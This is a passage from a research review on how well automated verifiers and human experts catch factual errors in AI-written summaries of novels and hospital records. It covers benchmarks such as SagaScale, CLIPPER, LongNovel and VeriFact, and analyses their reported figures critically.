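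Better retrieval can close some of the gap. In *FABLES* and NoCha, giving a model five passages retrieved with BM25 worked poorly for novels, but a search can also use a document's structure. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) compares such a search with an ordinary one on articles of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. With the structured search, 81.0% of answers were correct, compared with 70.4% with the ordinary one. The structured search did about as well as giving the model the full article, while using a quarter of the text. These articles are much shorter than a novel, where most reversals would be harder to find.

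### SagaScale: retrieve once, keep searching or read it all

A model can also choose what to look up next. In *SagaScale*, Du and colleagues compared this approach with simple retrieval and full context on their questions about English and Chinese novels. Simple retrieval gave the model three passages of 512 tokens. The search agent could send up to eight queries before answering, reading three passages after each. With full context, the model received the entire novel.

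DeepSeek-R1, rather than people who had read the novels, wrote the questions from encyclopedia summaries and matching passages of the books. GPT-4o checked the answers on the web. The researchers reviewed 100 questions and found that all could be answered from the book and 95 were fully correct. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers, and its grades agreed closely with people's on a sample (kappa 0.92).

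The table includes only novels that fit in each model's context window. The rows cover different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Model | Simple retrieval | Search agent | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
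| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| Average of 14 set-ups | 51.5% | 58.0% | 62.4% |

Full context beat the agent in eight of the 14 set-ups. Some of the agent's six wins may be due to formatting errors in the full-context answers. Given a whole novel, o1 failed to put its answer in the required format 31% of the time. If those answers were all marked wrong, o1 got 75% of the others right, which is better than its score as an agent. The same calculation also reverses the result for Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who uses such a model as a verifier should check the wrongly formatted answers before concluding that it cannot handle the book.

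With simple retrieval, the choice of model hardly mattered. Across all the novels, every score was between 43.5% and 52.3%, and on two-thirds of the questions the models were either all right or all wrong, so the outcome evidently depended on the passages retrieved. Searching again helped a great deal. Of the questions that no model could answer from the first three passages, 72.6% were answered by at least one agent.

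An agent also has to stop searching at the right point. Some models tended to give a wrong answer rather than report that the passages were insufficient, and these models generally did worse as agents. Du and colleagues suggest that overconfident models end the search too soon. Even a cautious agent might stop too soon when checking a claim about the source of Pip's fortune, because its first search could return a plain statement that Miss Havisham is paying, with no sign that more evidence is needed. Instructing the agent to look for later passages that contradict the claim would make it more likely to continue.

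SagaScale cannot show how well any of the three methods would reject a false claim. Each question has a short answer in the book, such as a name or a number, and none requires a model to establish that a scene never takes place, as the claim about *Yellowface* did.

### Whole texts, and the order of their parts

A verifier that is given all of *Great Expectations* has both chapter 18 and chapter 39, but it must still find the second and give it more weight than the first. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that an automatic verdict can depend on where the evidence appears in the source. They tested GPT-4o as a verifier on eight sets of summaries that people had labelled, with sources averaging roughly 800 to 7,600 words.

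For five of the sets, Wan and colleagues rearranged the source articles or sections so that those most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. The balanced accuracy of GPT-4o's verdicts changed by 2.4 to 7.8 points from the original order, depending on the set. The largest change was on news, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the most similar articles came first. These articles had originally been in random order, so a person who read them all would have no reason to change a verdict after the rearrangement. The news set has only 90 summaries, so some of the difference may be chance.

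No position for the most relevant material was best for every set. Averaged over the five sets, balanced accuracy was 63.3% when that material came first, 61.7% when it was in the middle and 63.1% when it came last. The middle was slightly worse, but the bigger problem is that rearranging the same evidence changes verdicts at all.

Wan and colleagues recommend avoiding this by checking each sentence of the summary against each source document separately and keeping the sentence's highest score. With this method, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy over all eight sets was 63.3%, almost the same as the 64.1% it reached with the full text.

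For a novel divided into chapters, however, this rule would accept every overturned claim. Chapter 18 supports the claim about Miss Havisham, so the claim would pass whatever chapter 39 contains. On one of the eight sets, which consists of news stories chosen because they conflict, the rule scored 53.0%, while checking against the full text scored 57.4%. Both figures are close to chance. Taking the lowest score instead would not help, because a true claim would fail whenever one chapter didn't mention it.

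*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model first checks small overlapping chunks for text that supports or conflicts with a claim, then judges the claim against the whole context. The second step is partly meant for claims whose support is spread across several chunks. It could also help if the first step found support in chapter 18 and conflict in chapter 39.

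Reading whole documents with a large model is slow and expensive, so *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small verifier that accepts up to 32,000 tokens. It was tested on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after a model had inserted errors into half of the answers. The verifier's recall on errors was 55%, compared with 6% for a version limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to truncate 95% of the inputs. The longer-context version's reported F1 of 0.50 implies that a little under half of its flags were correct.

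This comparison shows that a verifier does worse when it ignores the rest of a document, but not whether the long verifier would beat one that checked every part in turn. A larger window also doesn't ensure that a model connects distant passages, such as Pip's mistake and Magwitch's return, which are tens of thousands of words apart. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues hid a word that the model could recover only from an earlier mention. The model recovered it reliably when the mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away, but struggled beyond 4,000.

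## CLIPPER and LongNovel: verifiers trained and tested on machine-made errors

A small verifier costs little to run, but training one takes thousands of labelled claims, ideally half of them false. Real summaries contain few false claims. In FABLES, 9.5% of claims were false and each label cost $1.65. At those rates, readers would have to judge about 84,000 claims to find 8,000 false ones, which would cost about $139,000. *MiniCheck* points out that labelling real errors is hard to scale up and that the existing collections are used mostly for testing.

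Researchers therefore have models produce the errors. Some also test verifiers on such errors, which is riskier because a verifier that is good at catching planted errors may be poor at catching the ones that occur naturally in summaries.

### Removing the evidence instead of changing the claim

MiniCheck trained its verifiers on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an older collection. In one of the two methods for making the synthetic examples, GPT-4 takes a fact and writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that Ana is older than Ben, one sentence could give Ana's year of birth and the other Ben's. GPT-4 builds a short document around these sentences, then writes another version that leaves one of them out and so no longer supports the same claim. The other method deletes one sentence at a time from real documents and has GPT-4 judge which facts the remaining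 text still supports.

Training on these examples also helped verifiers catch real errors. On ten data sets labelled by people, the best MiniCheck verifier averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Without the synthetic examples, it averaged 59.9%. The training helped even though many of its labels were wrong. When three of the researchers rechecked 80 examples, the automatic label matched their agreed verdict about 79% of the time.

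How the training errors are made seems to matter. When GPT-4 simply put errors into summary sentences, a verifier trained on the results did worse than chance on held-out examples of the Ana-and-Ben kind. Those examples were synthetic too, so the comparison doesn't show how that verifier would have done on real errors.

The synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words, and none of the ten test sets requires combining evidence from distant parts of a text, which checking a claim about a novel often requires.

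### CLIPPER: claims written from an outline

In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) generated claims about 479 public-domain books averaging 90,000 tokens. They first compressed each book by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet outline every chapter in at most seven events and GPT-4o summarise the whole book in about 600 tokens. The outlines were about a tenth as long as the books.

Claude used this material to write pairs of true and false claims that differ in one detail, as in NoCha, along with an explanation that cites chapters. In one pair, rustlers steal a herd of cattle, which later turns up with a General Pasquale in the true claim and with a man named Harrison in the false one. Half of the claims combine events from a single chapter, and the other half draw on at least two. Claude removed 59% of its claims as duplicates, and GPT-4o removed another 2.4% that the outlines did not support.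 The roughly 19,000 claims that remained cost five cents each, compared with about $1.70 each for NoCha's.

Pham and colleagues checked 66 of the claims by hand, using six books that the checker knew well, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and found no fault in 83%. When Claude wrote claims directly from the full text, only 27% of 52 were faultless. Most of the difference came from duplicates, explanations that cited the wrong chapters, and claims that included clues about where to look. Six claims in each sample were invalid (9.1% and 11.5%), such as "false" claims that were arguably true. Compression therefore produced fewer faulty claims, but the evidence that it made the labels more reliable is weak. GPT-4o could not have caught an error in an outline, because it compared the claims with the outline, not the book.

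A model might learn to recognise false claims by their wording, so Pham and colleagues had their trained models judge the test claims without the book or its title. The models got 14% to 25% of pairs right, no better than guessing, which suggests that they couldn't identify the false claims from wording alone.

### How much carries over to readers' claims

Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 of the claims. The table shows the share of pairs each model got right before and after training, on the team's own test and on the claims that readers wrote for NoCha. ProLong is a version of Llama 3 adapted to long texts.

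| Model | Own test, before | Own test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

The models gained 23 to 48 points on their own test and 8 to 16 on NoCha, so about a third of the improvement carried over. That fraction overstates the transfer, because Llama and ProLong would have risen to about 25% on NoCha just by losing a bias towards one answer. The trained models score about 50 points above chance on their own test and seven points above chance on NoCha's reader-written claims. The best model on NoCha at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 67.4%.

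Pham and colleagues suggest that readers ask about details too small to appear in an outline. This is plausible, since a chapter has far more than seven events, but they didn't test it. Length could also contribute, since they left out books of more than 128,000 tokens and NoCha's longest book has 336,000. But longer books were no harder in their own test.

One of their experiments suggests another reason. They trained ProLong on claims about short stories that average 742 tokens. It then got 63.0% of pairs right on the test about whole books, a gain of 28 points, compared with 40 points from training on books. On NoCha, where readers wrote the claims, it scored 24.1%, which is chance. Much of the gain on machine-made claims evidently doesn't require training on long texts, and may come from learning the task and how such claims are built. Training on whole books added eight points on NoCha,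 which lifted ProLong above chance.

Training on harder claims didn't help either. A model trained only on single-chapter claims did better than one trained only on multi-chapter claims, even at judging multi-chapter claims (78.2% against 74.8%). Pham and colleagues attribute this to the models' small size.

On claims that span chapters, the trained Qwen accepted 97 false ones and rejected only 37 true ones. Of the false claims it accepted, 43% had a changed event, 32% a changed person and 6% a changed time. Without knowing how many claims of each kind the test contains, we can't tell whether the model is good at spotting wrong times or was rarely tested on them.

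### LongNovel: planted errors and accidental ones

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, tests verifiers on whole summaries. It uses stretches of consecutive chapters, about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, from 29 Chinese novels and a set of English ones. For the Chinese novels, one person summarised each short section and two others corrected the result. The English section summaries, also written by people, came from an existing collection. Gemini 3 Pro then condensed the section summaries into a single summary of 900 to 1,500 words.

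Some of the faulty summaries contain planted errors. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote human summaries according to eight prompts, one for each type of error:

- a wrong person, place or organisation
- a wrong number
- a wrong relationship between characters
- a statement turned into its opposite
- an altered event
- events in the wrong order
- a false cause
- an invented action or thought

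In the original summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, John Dashwood's wife persuades him to give his sisters nothing, but in the altered version she persuades him to provide for them generously.

Other errors arose by accident when GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised the novels. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the summaries from 0 to 5 and gave reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision based on both assessments. Summaries that scored below 3 count as faulty.

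The test has 600 summaries, half of them faulty. It contains 212 condensed human summaries, 156 with planted errors and 232 written by the three models. If all the human summaries count as clean, 144 of the 300 faulty ones have accidental rather than planted errors.

This mixture would let a verifier score above chance without reading the novel. At 100,000 tokens, a verifier that flagged everything the three models wrote, and nothing else, would catch 30 of the 50 faulty summaries and accept 38 of the 50 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. There is no evidence that any verifier does this, but *LongNovel* does not report a test with the novel left out, such as the one Pham and colleagues ran.

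### Scores at 16,000 and 100,000 tokens

The table gives balanced accuracy at the shortest and longest settings, and the last two columns break down the result at 100,000 tokens. The 95% confidence intervals are available only for the commercial models.

| Verifier | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 95% interval at 100,000 | Faulty summaries caught | Clean summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
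| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83% | 75–90% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 74% | 65–82% | 78% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 77.5% | 68% | 61–75% | 38% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% | 58–76% | 68% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 67% | 60–74% | 36% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 58% | not reported | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 48% | not reported | 18% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel | 77.3% | 76% | not reported | 54% | 98% |
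| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 31% | not reported | 0% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 score the same at 100,000 tokens but would suit different users. Claude caught almost twice as many faulty summaries as DeepSeek-v3, which missed nearly two-thirds of them. But Claude also wrongly flagged a third of the clean summaries, while DeepSeek-v3 rarely flagged one.

The intervals are wide because there are only 100 summaries at this length. The intervals for DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.2-chat overlap, so the nine-point gap between them may be due to chance. Most systems did worse on longer texts, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. The summaries also differ from one length to the next, so length may not be the only cause of the declines.

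MiniCheck's 31% is lower than guessing would score. *LongNovel* attributes such results to missing or unusable answers, which it counts as wrong, so reversing MiniCheck's verdicts would not necessarily make it useful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% at 100,000 tokens because it repeated itself or wrote a summary of the novel instead of a verdict. The test was also far outside MiniCheck's intended use, which is to check one sentence at a time against short passages. Even at 16,000 tokens, it accepted almost every summary, faulty or not.

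DeepSeek-v4-flash made mistakes too. In one historical novel, an emperor leads 40,000 men against a rebel prince, while 70,000 others have left for a war in what is now Vietnam. A summary of the novel wrongly has 70,000 men putting down the rebellion. DeepSeek gave it full marks, perhaps because both numbers appear in the novel.

### Training, reasoning steps, retrieval and votes

Training on LongNovel's own examples helped most. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on 100,000-token texts from 48% to 76%, although the training texts were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. When trained only on the examples written by the three models, Qwen3-8B scored 71% at 100,000 tokens but only 57.7% at 16,000, hardly better than without training. Adding the planted errors to the training raised its score at 16,000 tokens to 77.3%.

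*LongNovel* treats this as proof that planted errors make good training material. But the test includes planted errors made with the same prompts. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B caught 41 more of the 100 faulty summaries with full training, and 48 of those 100 have planted errors, so the whole gain could have come from them. The full training set was also larger, which may itself have helped.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning at 100,000 tokens raised Claude's score by eight points, lowered DeepSeek-v3's by six and barely changed GPT-5.2-chat's. With 100 summaries, each of these changes could be due to chance. The order of the prompt made a bigger difference for Claude, whose score fell from 67% to 48% when the summary came before the novel instead of after it.

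For retrieval, the researchers cut each summary into pieces of about a sentence and matched each piece with a part of the novel. A summary counted as faulty if any piece failed both the check against that part and a recheck against the full text. GPT-5.2-chat did about as well this way (75%) as with the whole text. DeepSeek-v3 dropped to 50%, catching 92% of faulty summaries but accepting only 8% of clean ones. As with claims split into atomic facts, small mistakes add up when every piece has to pass. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of pieces, a clean summary of 50 pieces would pass only about 8% of the time.

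A majority vote among DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude scored 82%, no better than DeepSeek alone. Voting helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes, but here two weaker models could outvote the best one.

### What the human check covered

Two researchers validated 204 of the 600 test summaries and agreed on which were faulty with a kappa of 0.902. They saw each faulty summary next to a clean one and compared both with the novel. As with NoCha's pairs, this made the task easier for people than for the verifiers, because the differences between the two versions largely show where the planted error is. The 0.902 therefore can't be used as a human score to compare with DeepSeek's 83%, and *LongNovel* has no figure for people who judged one summary at a time.

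The kappa also doesn't show how often the machine-made labels were right. The paper doesn't report how many labels the annotators changed, and two-thirds of the test had no such check.

Comparing two versions can also hide errors that both contain. Gemini may have introduced mistakes when it condensed the human summaries, and a version with planted errors made from the same material could share them. If a verifier caught one of these mistakes in a "clean" summary, the catch would be counted as a false alarm. Claude rejected 34% of the clean summaries. Some of those rejections may have been correct for this reason, but others were plainly wrong. It rejected one summary for describing a man as someone's eldest brother, which he is.

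### Verifiers that resemble the labellers

Labels made by models can favour similar verifiers. If GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all miss a reversed order of events, the summary is labelled error-free, and a verifier that also misses the error is scored as correct. Errors that people missed had the same effect in *STORYSUMM*, but people don't have training data in common with the verifier.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) documents a related bias in which a model judging other models' answers favours models trained on data it generated, especially on subjective questions. The study tested judges rather than verifiers, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

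The LongNovel scores show no such favouritism among the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserted some of the test's errors and an earlier Claude did some of the labelling, yet Sonnet 4.5 scored well below DeepSeek-v4-flash, whose family did neither. Favouritism is more likely with the trained Qwen models. They learned from thousands of these labels, so they may have picked up the labellers' oversights along with their standards, and sharing those oversights would raise their scores on the test.

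### Errors that planting leaves out

A planted error usually changes one detail in one sentence to something the text contradicts. In FABLES, by contrast, readers needed indirect reasoning to reject half of the unfaithful claims, and one in nine unfaithful claims was about the book as a whole. None of LongNovel's eight prompts is for generating false statements about a novel's structure or theme, but one is for inventing actions and thoughts that nothing in the text supports, such as a character's satisfaction after an execution.

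The rules for LongNovel's two human checkers count simplified motives, vague wording and reasonable inferences as faithful. This avoids disputes but also excludes many of the half-true claims that outnumbered the false ones in part of FABLES. No one would think to plant an error like GPT-4 Turbo's invention of an Instagram influencer from the back pages of a fantasy romance.

Planting also changes the mix of errors. LongNovel spreads its eight types fairly evenly, though a summariser may not make them equally often. This affects the overall score because some types are much easier to catch. GPT-5.2-chat correctly identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of errors in the order of events. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that summarisers trained on two news collections made very different errors, and verifiers trained on synthetic errors did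 poorly on both.

More recent comparisons outside fiction mostly agree. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every system for reviewing scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions planted by a model. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports a substantial gap between GPT-5.4's results on synthetic errors and its results on 147 errors from published corrections. Those 147 were also the simpler cases, since replacing a few words could fix them.

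*HalluPeer* (2026) is the main exception besides *MiniCheck*. A detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews caught all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest, or roughly 250 reviews, so someone checking its flags would find about 13 false alarms for every real error.

For novels, there is still no comparison of how well verifiers catch planted errors and summarisers' own mistakes. Readers rather than models planted the false claims in NoCha, so the CLIPPER models' 32% score there doesn't show how well they would catch a summariser's mistakes. *LongNovel* tests both kinds of error, but its published scores combine them.

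## VeriFact: clinicians check hospital summaries against patient records

A 77-year-old man went into hospital with an infection of the bile ducts. An AI summary of his stay attributes his breathing tube to worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, he had the tube for a procedure, and it came out shortly afterwards. This error is more serious than a similar one in a summary of a novel, because the next doctor might treat the man as sicker than he was.

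*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that flagged this error by checking the summary against the man's electronic record. On AI-written summaries, the system's best set-ups agreed with clinicians' settled verdicts on 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Most of that agreement was on claims the record plainly supports. Clinicians agreed much less about which claims to reject, both with one another and with VeriFact.

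### How the system reaches a verdict

VeriFact first splits the summary into sentences or, in a second version, has Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rewrite it as atomic claims. It splits every note in the patient's record the same way and stores the pieces, called facts, with the note's type and time.

For each claim, VeriFact searches these facts by meaning and by shared words. Another model sorts the results by relevance, and VeriFact keeps up to 50 of them. Llama then uses these facts to label the claim and give a reason for the label. A claim is "supported" if the record fully backs it, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it.

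The choice of splitting model probably matters. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had several models split clinical notes into facts. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

### What the clinicians had read

The test used the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital, where they had been in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Each patient had two summaries of the same stay, one by a doctor at the time and one by Llama. Splitting both summaries in both ways produced 13,290 claims. (The final data set, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), has 13,070.)

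Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each claim without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. The majority verdict became the final label. For 478 claims, all three chose different labels, so two more clinicians judged the claim. If those two disagreed, a third joined them to reach a consensus. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. All the clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

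Unlike the people in FABLES, who had read the novels, the clinicians could search the record for keywords instead of reading it through. They had also never treated these patients. The record had no notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department or outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the original summaries could consult such notes and had talked to the patients and to colleagues, so a claim in a doctor's summary may be true even if it does not appear in the record.

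The record can also be wrong. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, and a mistaken diagnosis can remain in earlier notes after someone has corrected it. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true and may retrieve the old diagnosis without the correction. Similarly, a search of *Great Expectations* may find only Pip's mistaken belief about where his fortune came from.

### Agreement with one clinician and with the majority

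Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's agreement with the settled label to two clinicians' agreement with each other, and suggest that the system exceeds the average clinician's ability. But the settled label is usually a majority verdict, which is easier to match than one clinician's label. If two clinicians agree on a share *a* of the claims, each agrees with the majority of three on about (1 + *a*)/2 of them. The third column uses this formula, with a small correction for claims on which all three differed.

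| Claims | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician with the settled label (estimate) | VeriFact with the settled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries, atomic claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| AI summaries, sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Doctors' summaries, atomic claims | 73.3% | 86% | 64.9% |
| Doctors' summaries, sentences | 66.6% | 83% | 66.8% |

The estimates favour the clinicians because each clinician's own vote helped to decide the label. A fair figure lies somewhere in the range between the first two columns of percentages. Judged against that range, VeriFact did at least as well as a clinician on sentences from AI summaries. It was near the bottom of the range on atomic claims from those summaries and below it on atomic claims from doctors' summaries.

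Doctors' summaries were hard to check partly because "not supported" was difficult to distinguish from "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged these two labels, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose to about 79% for both atomic claims and sentences. About a fifth of the sentences from doctors' notes also couldn't be judged true or false because they were instructions, questions, fragments or too vague, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims that Llama made from the same text.

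### Agreement on the claims that matter

The next table shows how often two clinicians agreed when at least one of the three had chosen a given label.

| Label chosen by at least one clinician | Number of claims | AI summaries, atomic | AI summaries, sentences | Doctors' summaries, atomic | Doctors' summaries, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 10,835 | 88.7% | 84.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
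| Not supported | 3,402 | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| Not addressed | 3,979 | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

The low figures partly result from how the groups were formed. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement is 33%. A group selected for containing at least one rare verdict will include many such cases.

Even so, all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402 claims that any of them had labelled that way. This range can be calculated from the average agreement and the number of three-way splits, because all 478 splits fall in the "not supported" group. The clinicians agreed more often that something was missing from the record. Among sentences from doctors' summaries, all three chose "not addressed" for at least a quarter of those that any of them had given that label.

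A similar calculation limits how well VeriFact can have found the claims that clinicians rejected. Besides raw agreement, Chung and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but estimates chance agreement differently. With "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, the estimate is

chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the average of the share of claims that VeriFact rejected and the share that the clinicians rejected. For atomic claims from AI summaries, one of the best set-ups had a raw agreement of 89.3% and an AC1 of 0.88. Allowing for rounding, *q* can be at most about 8%.

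Out of every 100 claims, then, VeriFact and the clinicians together made at most 16 rejections. They disagreed on almost 11 claims, and each disagreement accounts for one rejection. That leaves at most about five rejections, and each claim that both rejected accounts for two, so they agreed on rejecting fewer than three claims. For every claim that both rejected, there were about four or more that only one of them did. VeriFact's F1 on rejected claims was therefore at most about 0.34, and Cohen's kappa would be at most about 0.3. AC1 is so much higher because it makes only a small correction for chance agreement when one label is rare, whereas kappa makes a large one.

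The same calculation for atomic claims from doctors' summaries gives an F1 of about 0.71, although raw agreement was only 79.0%. VeriFact looks worse on these summaries by that measure, but it was more useful for picking out claims that the record doesn't support, which were far more common. Many of those claims came from conversations and notes missing from the record and were not errors.

Another verifier tested on these data also had trouble with the rare "not supported" label. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports that about 29% of the verifier's "not supported" flags were correct and that it caught about 18% of such claims. These claims made up roughly 8% of the total, so the flags were more than three times as accurate as random ones. The final VeriFact study added newer judges, including models from the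 Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, so Llama's results don't show how well the method can work with a current model.

### Are records easier to check than novels?

Pairs of clinicians gave the same label to 88.5% of atomic claims, slightly less often than the two readers in FABLES, who agreed on 91.3% of claims from AI summaries of novels. Retrieval worked much better on patient records than on novels. In FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo judged 66% of claims correctly from five retrieved passages, while VeriFact reached 89% with 50 short facts and two labels.

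A likely reason is that there was less to search. The typical patient had 25 notes averaging about 375 words, roughly 9,000 words in all, which is less than a tenth of the length of an average novel in NoCha. The notes also repeat information and state it more directly than novels usually do. For example, the claim that the 77-year-old had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, matches a physician's entry that he "has a history of COPD".

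VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims from AI summaries rose from 70.9% when it had five facts to 77.3% with ten, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. Some claims may need evidence from several entries, or the search may have ranked the right entry too low. Sorting the claims by evidence scope, as Karpinska and colleagues did for NoCha, would help separate these explanations.

Listing the 50 facts chronologically with their dates, instead of sorting them by relevance, raised agreement on atomic claims only slightly, from 86.0% to 88.8%. It made no clear difference on sentences (92.1% against 92.7%).

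### Causes, plans and findings that were ruled out

The clinical claims most like the difficult ones about novels are about why something happened. One was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact retrieved seven facts. A nurse had noted that he took the Ambien, and a resident had written that his pain medicines may have contributed to the confusion. But in two other entries, doctors blamed an infection.

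When the facts were sorted by relevance, VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported" because of the infection. When the same seven facts were sorted by time, it labelled the claim "supported" and cited the nurse's note, which shows only that he took the pill. No entry states that the pill caused the confusion, so the first verdict is better. As with the Prince's reason for banishing Romeo, the record can show that both events happened without showing that one caused the other.

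A plausible cause is especially easy to accept. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent documents written by physicians and by AI for patients starting targeted drug treatment. The main risk it found in the AI versions was that they stated reasonable medical inferences as facts about the patient when nothing in the record established them. A checker who relies on medical knowledge rather than the record would be inclined to accept these statements.

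Splitting a summary into separate claims can distort what it says doctors ruled out. One AI summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an ultrasound of the heart, and said they showed no sign of various conditions. From this, Llama extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no sign of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. Someone who knows medicine would see that this claim is absurd, because a heart ultrasound can't detect an eye infection, but the original sentence may only have been badly phrased.

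A summary can also misstate how certain a finding is. If it turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", it gets the course of the illness wrong even though the word appears in the notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a model checks claims against a summary by the clinician who cared for the patient. The model is instructed to count a claim as contradicted if it states a possibility as fact or hedges a definite finding.

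*One note in three* (2026) suggests that automatic checks are weakest on such judgments. It examined notes by three AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation. A panel of models from two families tried to confirm each suspected error. It confirmed three kinds of error at only a fifth to a seventh of the rate for the category it confirmed most often: plans or possibilities written as done or definite, text under the wrong heading, and omissions (6.1%). The low rates don't show that these errors are rare, because the panel was more likely to confirm errors it could verify directly, and whether a fact should have been in the note is a matter of judgment.

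An accurate quotation may not support the claim attached to it. In *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, a model reported abdominal pain but cited an accurate quotation about rectal bleeding as evidence. An editor who checked only that the quotation was in the note would have approved the mistake. The system rejected more claims for citing real text that supported a different clinical claim than for citing invented evidence.

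### Experts checking other medical texts

Checking whether a summary includes a given fact is easier to automate, because the checker needs only the summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts that a discharge summary should contain. Seven physicians then judged whether AI summaries contained them, and their majority verdict was the standard. A jury of several models agreed with that standard more closely than a single physician did, with a kappa of 0.81 compared with 0.67. The models also decided by majority vote, so part of their lead may come from comparing a group with an individual. This approach detects omissions, which VeriFact cannot, but it doesn't check for false claims elsewhere in the summary.

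Overall ratings have less to do with finding errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and organisation. Its scores agreed well with clinicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. That level of agreement could be enough for comparing summarisers. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

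Checking claims that a verifier has already accepted comes closer to finding individual errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested AI answers based on European guidelines for heart disease. In a blind review of 100 accepted claims, experts found five that were wrong, though none was an outright invention. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of 170, and another changed a recommendation from the second rank to the first.

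The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. Of these 11 claims, 3 (27.3%) were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 chosen at random (2.2%). The study's estimate, adjusted for this mix, is that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

Disputed claims are therefore a good place for an expert to start. But the 3.2% estimate implies that they make up only about 4% of accepted claims and contain roughly a third of the errors. The one-third figure is very uncertain because the sample contained only five errors. If it is about right, an expert who reviewed only the disputed claims would miss most of the errors.

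## Book summaries and debates judged by people who have not read the text

The clinicians who tested VeriFact could search a patient's record without reading all of it. In other experiments, judges see almost none of the text but get help from a person or model with access to it. If such judges reached the same verdicts as informed readers, nobody would have to pay people to read the whole text.

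### A book in 200 pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the work of judging a book summary into steps that take a person a few minutes each. They made the summaries by hierarchical merging, which Kim and colleagues later used for FABLES. A program cuts the book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. The model then merges 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries at a time, usually reaching a single summary after three rounds. At each step, its input also includes its summaries of what came before.

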